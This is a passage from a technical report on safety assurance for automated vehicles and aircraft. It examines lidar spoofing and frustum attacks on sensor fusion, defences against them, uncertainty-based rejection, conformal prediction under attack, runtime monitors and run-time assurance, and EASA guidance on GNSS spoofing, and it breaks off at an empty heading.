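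Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, examined how much such systems rely on each sensor. They added errors to the detections used by EagerMOT, a program that tracks objects with a camera and a lidar. Random camera errors of 100 pixels made little difference, but lidar errors of half a metre made tracking much worse. With lidar alone, the program came within 8.5% of its performance with both sensors.

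The camera had little influence because an ordinary camera detection is a flat box in the image, which gives a direction but no distance. The planner needs distances, which come from the lidar. A design that uses lidar to locate objects and the camera mainly to confirm them inherits the lidar's errors. When the researchers altered only the lidar data in simulations of Baidu's Apollo driving software, a version that used both sensors braked hard for an object that wasn't there in one test and hit a stopped car in another.

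### The frustum attack

Hallyburton and Pajic, in *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*, explain how false lidar data can remain consistent with a genuine camera image. A flat box drawn on the image covers a region of space shaped like a pyramid with its tip cut off, called a frustum. Objects of different sizes can fill the same box if they are at different distances along the frustum. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres looks as wide as an object 0.9 metres wide at 15 metres.

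In a frustum attack, the false lidar points lie in front of or behind a real object, along the same line of sight. The camera still detects something in that direction, so late fusion may match the camera's box to the false points. If those points move towards the car, the software predicts an imminent collision with an object that is really much farther away. It may also lose track of the real object.

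### Keeping a separate score for each sensor

Tracking software commonly gives each possible object a score,

*L* = ln(*P*true / *P*false)

where *P*true is the probability that the object is real and *P*false the probability that it is a false alarm. A detection that fits the object's expected movement raises the score. If a sensor fails to detect the object, the software adds ln(1 − *P*D), a negative number, where *P*D is the chance that the sensor would detect a real object there.

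Suppose a phantom appears in every lidar scan but never in the camera image. Using invented numbers again, say each lidar detection adds 1.5 to the phantom's score. The camera normally detects 70% of real objects, so each miss subtracts 1.2. The score still rises by 0.3 per scan. If it starts at even odds, after 20 scans the software assigns a 99.7% probability that the phantom is real.

Hallyburton and colleagues' data-asymmetry monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor alongside the combined one. In this example, the lidar score rises by 1.5 per scan while the camera score falls by 1.2, so the gap grows by 2.7 per scan. After four scans it passes the limit of 10, and the monitor marks the object as invalid. The monitor is less effective against a frustum attack because the real object keeps the camera score high.

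The researchers' other defence is to estimate distance from clues in the camera image. Given the usual width of cars, for instance, a car-shaped image is unlikely to come from an object 0.9 metres wide at 15 metres. The software tracks the camera and lidar objects separately, then combines the tracks with a method called covariance intersection, which allows for errors that the sensors may share. If two sensors each measure a distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a method that assumes independent errors gives a combined standard deviation of 1.4 metres, while covariance intersection keeps it at 2 metres.

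### How well the two defences worked

Hallyburton and colleagues tested four designs on 36 driving scenes from the KITTI dataset and 135 from nuScenes. They altered the lidar data directly, as malicious software or hardware inside the sensor might. The table gives the share of scenes in which an attack made the car perceive danger that was not there, with the KITTI figure first.

| False lidar data | Lidar only | Late fusion | Late fusion with monitor | Track-level fusion |
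|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom object added | 97%, 100% | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Old scans replayed | 33%, 31% | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Old scans replayed in reverse | 36%, 32% | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Real object removed | 5%, 5% | 5%, 14% | 5%, 4% | 0%, 3% |
| Real object shifted along the line of sight | 65%, 67% | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

Ordinary late fusion barely helped against the frustum attack in the last row, the monitor helped somewhat, and track-level fusion stopped it in every KITTI scene and about 99% of the nuScenes scenes. There were 36 KITTI scenes, so finding no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The paper's introduction reports unsafe outcome rates below 5% for all attacks with track-level fusion, but its detailed results include rates of 8% and 14% for replayed KITTI scans.

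These percentages don't include the opposite error, in which the car treats the road as clear when it isn't. Both defences look worse when missed objects are counted. When an attack removed a real object from the KITTI lidar data, the lidar-only design missed an average of 0.49 more objects per frame than it did without the attack. Late fusion reduced this increase to 0.06, because the camera could still detect the object. With the monitor, it went back up to 0.42, and with track-level fusion it was 0.43.

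Both defences treat an object as false if only one sensor reports it. This removes phantoms, but it can also remove a pedestrian whom an attacker has hidden from the lidar. Track-level fusion also missed somewhat more objects when there was no attack. For a safety case, if sensors disagree about whether something is in the road, the vehicle should treat it as a possible obstacle until further evidence settles the question. The published results do not show how often that rule would make a car slow down unnecessarily.

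### Whether more kinds of sensor make a car safer

Tesla relies on cameras and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Tesla's published evidence includes examples that Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, showed at a conference in 2021. In these, the older software with radar repeatedly lost track of a braking car ahead, or slowed because of a bridge, and the camera-only software did better. The examples show that a poor radar can make a car's decisions worse, but Tesla chose them, and they concern one radar and one way of using it.

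Waymo, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, argues that different sensors cover one another's weaknesses. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting a radar. Waymo's main evidence is its crash record. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than they would expect from human drivers. That is much stronger evidence about safety on the road than a few selected clips, but it compares Waymo's whole system with people, so it does not show how the cars would perform without lidar. Musk also said that Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways because their sensors conflicted, but Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025.

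Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has developed a camera system and a separate radar and lidar system, each designed to detect the surroundings on its own. The company argues that the two would rarely make the same serious mistake together. In the earlier table, however, a common cause behind 1% of failures made two sensors fail together about 100 times as often. Heavy rain can affect all three kinds of sensor, so Mobileye's argument depends on measurements of how often the two systems fail together.

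Designers can answer Musk's question about which sensor wins by comparing the harm from missed obstacles with the harm from phantom braking. Suppose two independent systems each miss 1 obstacle in 100, and each brakes for a phantom obstacle once every 1,000 km. If the car brakes when either system reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 in 10,000 but brakes for a phantom about every 500 km. Requiring both to agree makes phantom braking rare, but the car then misses about 1 obstacle in 50. Tesla's objection is strongest where frequent phantom braking would cause crashes.

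Hallyburton and colleagues' results give each side some support. When the attack replayed old scans, adding a camera to the lidar raised the share of KITTI scenes with false danger from 33% to 44%. However, the researchers had not tuned that fusion software, and track-level fusion of camera and lidar data lowered the share to 8%. These attacks altered only lidar data, so they would not have affected a car without lidar. The same researchers found that false camera data had little effect on cars that also used lidar.

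Removing lidar and radar eliminates their disagreements with the cameras but does not correct the cameras' own mistakes. Comparing images from several cameras with overlapping views can reveal a broken lens or a loose mounting, but darkness or glare may affect all the cameras. A safety case for a camera-only car therefore has to show how the car detects errors that its cameras share.

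## Rejecting uncertain outputs of learned perception

When no second sensor can expose an error, the vehicle can still discard an output of the neural network that interprets its sensor data if that output looks too uncertain or inconsistent. Engineers designed this method, called rejection, mainly for poor images and unfamiliar objects. Forged data are harder to reject because the network may assign complete confidence to its interpretation of them.

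### A model that can decline to answer

The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) recall in *SelectiveNet*. A model with a reject option has two parts: a prediction *f* and an acceptance rule *g*. For an input *x*, *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system uses the prediction and 0 if it rejects it. Usually *g* compares an uncertainty score with a threshold. Two figures describe the result:

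coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) × *g*(*x*)] / coverage

E is the average over all inputs, *y* is the truth, and *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Coverage is therefore the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted cases.

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 images and gets 500 wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as the threshold rises.

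| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong outputs accepted | Selective risk | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 92% | 210 | 2.3% | 510 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90 | 1.1% | 1,590 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 30 | 0.5% | 3,530 |

Raising the threshold to 0.6 costs fewer than two correct outputs for each error it removes. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 costs 32.

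*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. Designers can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the first approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the network's top five guesses would miss the true label in at most 2% of accepted cases. The network accepted almost 60% of the test images. A car could hardly drive if its vision system rejected two in five camera images. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

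### Where the uncertainty score comes from

**Calibrated confidence** is the simplest score. A typical classifier gives each label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ and converts the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in label *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If the raw scores for car, pedestrian and cyclist are 5, 2 and 1 and the "temperature" *T* is 1, the confidence in "car" is 94%. Networks are often overconfident, so engineers adjust *T* until confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. At *T* = 2, the confidence in "car" falls to 74%. If the calibration is good and new images resemble the test images, about 74% of the outputs with that confidence are correct. The formula makes the confidences add up to 1 across the labels the network was trained on. A network trained only on car, pedestrian and cyclist therefore divides all its confidence among those three labels,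 even when the image shows a horse.

Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of five scores for detecting unfamiliar images. No score was best on every dataset and model, but simply using the model's highest confidence as the score did best overall.

An **ensemble** is a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used as the score. This method assumes that the networks make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images may fail on the same inputs, which is the common-cause problem again. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles good enough for testing a system before release, but not for most safety-critical uses during operation.

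**Distance from the training data** measures how unusual an input looks to the network. One common version is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

where *h* is the list of internal values (features) that the network calculates for the input, *μ* is the average list for training images with the same label, and Σ is now their covariance. With a single feature, *d* is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The method assumes that unfamiliar objects produce unfamiliar features. Hodge and colleagues warn that they may not, since a new object can have the same texture or shape as a familiar one.

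An **uncertainty wrapper** estimates a network's error rate from the circumstances, such as rain, darkness or object size, without changing the network. It sorts test images into groups by these factors and calculates an upper limit on the error rate in each group. If the network made no errors on 300 images in a group, the error rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence. The method assumes that the listed factors explain most of the errors and that the vehicle can measure them correctly while driving.

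### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible labels. In a common version, it works as follows.

1. Take *n* calibration images with known labels that the network did not use in training.
2. Score each image by how badly the network's output fits the true label, for example 1 minus the confidence in that label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and call the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, *q*. Here α is the failure rate the designers accept.
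4. For a new image, keep every label whose score is at most *q*.

With 999 calibration images and α at 5%, *q* is the 950th smallest score. If *q* is 0.7, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 30%. If the model assigns an image 55% for "pedestrian" and 35% for "cyclist", the set includes both labels, and the system can reject the image as ambiguous.

The guarantee is

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

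and it requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The argument works even if the network is poor, although a poor network will produce large sets. (Papers on conformal prediction call this probability "coverage" too, but it is different from the share of cases accepted.)

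The guarantee is an average over all images. If 1% of images are foggy, the sets could leave out the true label in every one of them and still meet the 95% target. The guarantee also doesn't limit the selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, to 5%. If the system accepts the 80% of images whose sets contain a single label, all the failures could be among them, and the selective risk could reach 5/80, or 6.25%.

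### How an attacker breaks the guarantee

An attacker chooses an image that gives the true label a bad score instead of picking one at random from the same source as the calibration images, so the image's place in the ranking is no longer random. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that attacks often cause the prediction sets to miss the true label much more frequently.

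*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which deals with attacks on computer networks, gives a short derivation. Let *F*(*q*) be the share of true labels with a score of *q* or less. If the attack raises those scores,

P(the true label is in the set) = *F*attack(*q*) < *F*clean(*q*) ≈ 1 − α

If the attacker can push the confidence in the true label close to zero, *F*attack(*q*) falls to almost zero. In the example above, suppose an altered image of a pedestrian gives 10% for "pedestrian" and 85% for "road sign". The score for "pedestrian" is 0.9, above the limit of 0.7, so the set contains only "road sign", and a system that accepts single-label sets would accept it.

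Researchers can restore the guarantee against limited attacks. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) requires it to hold for every altered image within a stated range of changes. Suppose no change in that range can alter a score by more than 0.1. If the system raises its limit from 0.7 to 0.8, the altered image keeps every label that the original would have had, so the 95% guarantee still applies. The higher limit also produces larger sets and more rejections. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also describes how to leave the sets unchanged and calculate how far the 95% rate could fall for each size of change. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, included attacks in the calibration data, which kept the rate within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack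 strengths.

All three methods assume a limit on what the attacker can change. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses a common test in which the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Deleting a pedestrian from a lidar scan is a far bigger change. A safety case that relies on a robust guarantee should state which changes the guarantee covers and compare them with the attacks researchers have already demonstrated on the same type of sensor.

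### Why forged data can look certain

An uncertainty score describes how clearly the data point to one answer. It contains no information about where the data came from, so low uncertainty is not evidence that a reading is authentic.

If an attacker reproduces the lidar returns of a real car well enough, the network receives an input much like its training examples. It labels the points "car", which fits their pattern even though no car is there. The phantom that stopped Yahia and colleagues' test car was detected with 74% confidence, so a threshold of 0.7 would not have rejected it. A replayed scan is even harder to reject, because it is a genuine recording and its distance from the training data may be normal.

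If an attack removes a pedestrian's points from the sensor data, the detector may report nothing there, leaving no low-scoring output to reject. An attacker who knows the network can also search for small changes that raise its confidence in the wrong label, so the wrong output may score too high to be rejected.

Fog can also cause high uncertainty, so high uncertainty does not show that an attack is under way. The system may still be right to reject the output, but evidence of forgery has to come from the signal checks and sensor comparisons described earlier.

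### Monitoring conditions, inputs and the model

Runtime monitors check during operation whether the vehicle may use a component's input or output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them by what they examine:

- Operating-conditions monitors check whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, usually with fixed rules about things such as position, speed or weather.
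- Input monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data, before the network processes them.
- Model-behaviour monitors look for signs of an error in the network's internal values or its output.

Many methods that their inventors call out-of-distribution detection use the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues class these methods as model-behaviour monitors, because an unusual value may come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. Only model-behaviour monitors are designed to catch errors that can occur inside the operational design domain on inputs that resemble the training data. Dario and colleagues give the example of adversarial images, which attackers alter to mislead a network.

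They tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a cone leading to the runway. The input monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected images with extreme values. The behaviour monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer when its detections were correct, then rejected outputs when those values fell outside that range.

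The first three columns of results are shares of all test images. The last follows from them.

| Monitors in use | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
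| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the wrong outputs, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the accepted errors to 12.0% of all images, not much worse than the 10.5% the monitors achieved. The selective risk hardly fell, and adding the input monitor to the other two did not lower it. The behaviour monitor discriminated best, with wrong outputs for 38% of the images it rejected, compared with about 22% for each of the others.

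The comparison is a little unfair to the conditions monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the landing cone even when the network reads them correctly. The network was also small, and the test was strict, counting a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

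A second experiment used test images degraded with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The input monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image. The behaviour monitor caught about one error in 17. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images. The input monitor rejected 19% of the images, but the network was wrong on only 31% of those, so the monitor did worse than rejecting images at random. Its four measurements respond strongly to noise but evidently not to every kind of blur.

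The experiment did not include spoofing, but the design is clearly vulnerable to it. Dario and colleagues suggest that the conditions monitor could take its position from a GPS-like sensor. A forged position could then make the monitor treat the aircraft as inside the landing cone when it is outside, or reject good images during a normal approach. The monitor is therefore one of the functions that share the satellite receiver's errors.

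### A readable monitor that caught no hazardous misses

Engineers can find it hard to explain why a monitor rejected an image. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, developed a monitor that uses readable "fuzzy" rules. Each rule predicts whether the object detector will make a mistake, based on how closely the current weather, scene, light and image quality match a typical example. The rules are called "fuzzy" because the match can be partial.

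The researchers trained the monitor on how a detector performed on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a set of driving images. It found ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable: city streets on clear nights and city streets on overcast days, each with particular levels of brightness, contrast and clarity. The researchers excluded both from the operational design domain. They then tested the monitor on the 87% of 2,626 other images that fell within the remaining conditions. They counted a miss as hazardous if the missed object was a stopped car ahead.

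| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses accepted | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses and left more of them than any other monitor, although Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it increases safety more than the others do. Its advantage was that it rarely interfered. They argue that it had little left to catch because they had already excluded the worst conditions. But the neural network caught most of the hazardous misses in the same conditions, though it had to reject most of the harmless images to do so.

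The sample is too small to show whether the fuzzy monitor catches hazardous misses, since its figures imply only about 11 of them. A monitor that rejected 3% of images at random would also have a 70% chance of catching none. All the monitors checked the same detector, so the caught and accepted shares should add up to the same total for each, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. The rules may still help engineers decide where a car should operate, but these results are not evidence that the monitor prevents collisions.

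### What an average hides

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) address a related problem in *CUBICS*. Their method doesn't reject individual images. It estimates how reliable a component is in each situation, such as rain at night, and updates the estimate as results come in. With no prior evidence either way, the estimate is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

so a situation with few trials stays close to 50%. They applied it to a detector trained on BDD100K and counted how many of the people in the validation images it found.

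| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure is based on almost 25,000 people and looks very precise, but it doesn't show how badly the detector did in fog at dawn or dusk. The low rate in those conditions comes from only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and the range would be wider if several of them stood in the same image. The designers could keep the car off the road in such conditions or collect more data before deciding.

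The method works only if the vehicle recognises the situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately recorded some clear-day results as foggy, even a small number of mislabelled results noticeably raised the estimate for fog. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that the method cannot account for unanticipated adversarial conditions. A detection rate from ordinary driving, even one carefully divided by weather and light, is therefore no evidence of how the detector would perform during an attack.

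### Writing the requirement

Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable target for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than a demand for "a robust OOD detector". They also point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. A network can handle a strange image correctly and misread an ordinary one, so a safety requirement should start from the error that could hurt someone. It needs to specify four things: the hazardous error, the highest acceptable miss rate, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the time allowed. For example:

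*If the detector fails to report a stopped vehicle in the car's lane within 40 metres, the monitor shall reject its output within 0.5 seconds in at least 99% of cases, with no more than one false rejection in ten hours of normal driving.*

The numbers are invented, but they show how much evidence such a requirement needs. To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch all of about 300 independent detector failures. Supporting the false-alarm limit takes about 30 hours of driving without a false rejection. If the requirement has to hold separately in rain, in fog and at night, each condition needs its own tests.

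The time a monitor has to catch an error depends on what happens after the error. In Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car scenario, the tracker loses the car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At the 10 frames a second they assume, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds. The monitor has less time than that, because the vehicle still has to switch to a backup or brake.

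### Several alarms in a row

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. A common remedy is to reject the perception output only after several alarms in a row.

If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so a false rejection would occur about once in 28,000 hours. In practice, consecutive frames are very similar, so low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 36 alarms an hour then come in about 7.2 runs, averaging five frames each, and 64% of the runs last at least three frames.

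The table counts each run as one rejection. Its last column assumes that the monitor has a 90% chance of flagging a real fault in each frame, independently of other frames.

| Alarms in a row before rejection | False rejections per hour, independent | False rejections per hour, correlated | Real fault rejected within 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 7.2 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.036 | 5.8 | 99% |
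| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.6 | 87% |
| 5 | almost none | 2.9 | 59% |

When errors are correlated, waiting for three alarms in a row removes only about a third of the false rejections and lets more real faults exceed the time limit. To reach one false rejection in ten hours, the monitor would have to wait for 21 alarms in a row. A car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres after the first alarm in that time, more than the 23 metres it needs to stop. Fixing whatever causes the long runs of false alarms, such as glare on the lens, would do more good than waiting longer.

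Correlation matters just as much for missed objects. The safety case by Salvi and colleagues uses a miss rate of about 23% per frame. The chance of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion if misses were independent, but about 12% if each miss had a 95% chance of being followed by another. Developers can measure such runs only in continuous recordings, but the runway, fuzzy-rule and CUBICS experiments all scored images one at a time.

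## Continuing safely after a sensor is rejected

When a vehicle rejects a sensor reading, it is still moving and now has less information to work with. A typical response follows this sequence:

1. Stop using the suspect reading, including in functions that receive it indirectly.
2. Estimate position and surroundings from the remaining sensors, and work out how quickly that estimate will get worse.
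3. Enter a degraded mode, which means continuing with fewer functions or tighter limits, such as a lower speed.
4. If the degraded mode cannot last until the end of the trip, reach a stable condition.
5. Decide when, if ever, to trust the sensor again.

False data already in the estimate stays there after the system cuts off the input. In the earlier example of a slow satellite drift, the false position had moved 50 metres by the time the averaging test raised an alarm. A navigation system that saves its estimates can undo this by returning to one from before the drift began and recalculating from there using inertial data alone. Because it may not know when the drift began, it has to go back further than seems necessary.

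An airliner may have hours left to fly, but its route is miles wide and a controller can often give it headings. A car can stop within seconds, but it may have only centimetres to spare in its lane and may stop somewhere dangerous.

### How long an aircraft can fly on inertial navigation

Planners commonly assume that an inertial system drifts by no more than 2 nautical miles per hour, 95% of the time, though good modern units often drift by less than 1. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, sideways drift stays within 1.6 nautical miles per hour 95% of the time. Dividing a route's sideways tolerance in nautical miles by 1.6 gives the time available in hours.

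| Route or procedure | Sideways tolerance | Time on inertial navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean route (RNP 10) | 10 nautical miles | 6.2 hours |
| Ocean route (RNP 4) | 4 nautical miles | 2.5 hours |
| Arrival or departure (RNAV 1) | 1 nautical mile | 37 minutes |
| Approach | 0.3 nautical miles | 11 minutes |

The actual times are shorter because the tolerance must also cover steering errors and any position error at the start. If a false satellite position has already moved the estimate half a mile sideways, an aircraft on an arrival route has about 19 minutes instead of 37. Distances from ground beacons can correct the drift and restart the time limit, provided the aircraft tunes the right beacons.

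### How long a car can stay in its lane

A car's accelerometer usually has a small constant error, or bias, *b*. After *t* seconds, a sideways bias produces a speed error of *bt* and a position error of

*e* = ½*bt*²

so the time until the error reaches a tolerance *e* is √(2*e*/*b*). The table uses the lane tolerances given earlier, 0.29 metres on local roads and 0.74 metres on motorways.

| Bias | Time on a local road | Time on a motorway |
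|---|---|---|
| 0.001 m/s² | 24 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 0.01 m/s² | 7.6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 0.05 m/s² | 3.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Even a good accelerometer can give a large error if the car's estimate of the road's slope is wrong. An uncorrected sideways tilt of half a degree adds an error of about 0.09 m/s² because the sensor picks up part of gravity.

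At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard at 6 m/s² stops in 2.8 seconds. With a bias of 0.05 m/s², it would barely stay in its lane on a local road. Gentler braking at 2 m/s² takes 7.4 seconds, which is too long to stay in the lane. If the false reading has already used up 10 cm of the tolerance, only 2.8 seconds remain, so even hard braking leaves no margin. To slow down gently, the car needs another way to find its lane, such as a camera that can detect the markings. The safety case should therefore state which source of lane position remains after each possible sensor rejection.

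The same formula would give an aircraft with a bias of 0.001 m/s² an error of 6.5 km after an hour. The actual error is much smaller because a growing position error also tilts the system's estimate of which way is down, and gravity then counteracts the error. The error from this bias oscillates every 84 minutes and peaks at about 1.3 km. Most of the steady drift comes from the gyroscopes.

### Run-time assurance

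Run-time assurance lets a vehicle use a complex component, such as a neural network, without proof that the component is always safe. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally operates the vehicle while a monitor checks that the vehicle stays within safe limits. If the vehicle is about to leave those limits, the system switches to a simpler, verified controller. The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller.

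The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) tests this idea on simulated F-16s. Before accepting a sequence of commands, the software checks that no aircraft would stall or come too close to another. The sequence must also end with the aircraft nearly level and moving apart for several seconds.

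The standards body ASTM published a version of this approach for drones in 2017, as F3269. According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aim is to let developers change the complex component without recertifying the aircraft, if the FAA accepts the monitors and architecture as sufficient.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that software enforcing run-time limits completed all 14 test points on a modified F-16 in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. The software relied on state information from the aircraft's existing systems, so the tests provide little evidence of how it would behave if that information were false.

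### The learned taxiing demonstration

Cofer describes a demonstration of run-time assurance on a taxiing aircraft, which Collins Aerospace and its partners built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images, and the steering follows that estimate. Other monitors estimate the same distance:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocity measured by the satellite receiver. It is the preferred source.
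- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or has a larger estimated error, and also uses it to correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations from the best earlier GPS or vision estimate. The system uses it when neither of the others is available.

The system uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. It also limits how far the aircraft can stray. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses a similar system as an example, with the aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. If the aircraft brakes at 1.5 m/s² (an invented figure), it needs 55 metres to stop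 from that speed and 14 metres from half of it. With a heading error of 2 degrees, it would move 1.9 metres sideways during the longer stop and 0.5 metres during the shorter one.

To imitate a defect, the researchers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm. They also trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to maintain safety in both cases. This is good evidence that the architecture can contain a badly trained network, but he gives no failure rate that a safety case could use. He also questions whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

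The demonstration did not cover spoofing, which could defeat this arrangement of monitors. The system uses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a spoofed GPS receiver can report high confidence. False GPS data could therefore stop the aircraft unnecessarily or hide a real drift towards the edge. The inertial monitor could then start from the same false position. Comparing the monitors would be safer than using the one with the highest confidence.

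*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a related design that checks the network on each image. If the check fails, the system takes another image, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Of 11,108 test images, 82.1% passed. If failures were independent, a limit of three would cause an abort about every three minutes at one position estimate per second, and a limit of five about every hour and a half. Failures tend to cluster, so real aborts would probably be more frequent. The analysis also assumes that new images resemble the test images, which may not be true during an attack.

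### What EASA recommends for crews

In aircraft with pilots, the crew carry out much of the fallback. EASA's Safety Information Bulletin 2022-02, Revision 4, published on 3 July 2026, is not mandatory, but it sets out what crews and airlines should do. Where spoofing is possible, EASA recommends that crews:

- check the aircraft's position against ground beacons where possible, and watch the navigation system's own estimate of its uncertainty
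- compare satellite time with another time source
- listen closely to air traffic control frequencies
- follow the manufacturer's instructions for that type of aircraft
- report irregularities that are unexpected, could affect safety or require a controller's help.

The uncertainty estimate should be treated with caution because it can be misleadingly small when a spoofed receiver reports high integrity. Where jamming is likely, crews should check that the ground beacons they need are available and be ready to switch to a procedure that does not use satellites.

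The bulletin adds standard phrases for talking to controllers. When a crew climbs because of a satellite-based terrain warning, they report "GNSS PULL UP" and their altitude so the controller can warn nearby aircraft. If the aircraft's clock seems wrong, the crew can request a time check.

Airlines may sometimes fly with broken equipment if a backup works. Before flights into affected areas, EASA wants them to ensure that the backups for satellite navigation work and that the backup for any broken system does not use satellites. An airline may make one exception to reach a place where engineers can repair the system. It should also plan non-satellite procedures for the whole flight where possible, and carry fuel for longer approaches and holding.

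Controllers' workload also limits how many aircraft they can guide. If ten aircraft lose satellite navigation together, all ten may need headings at once. EASA therefore recommends that air traffic services regularly reassess how many aircraft they can handle and how far apart they should keep them.

### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

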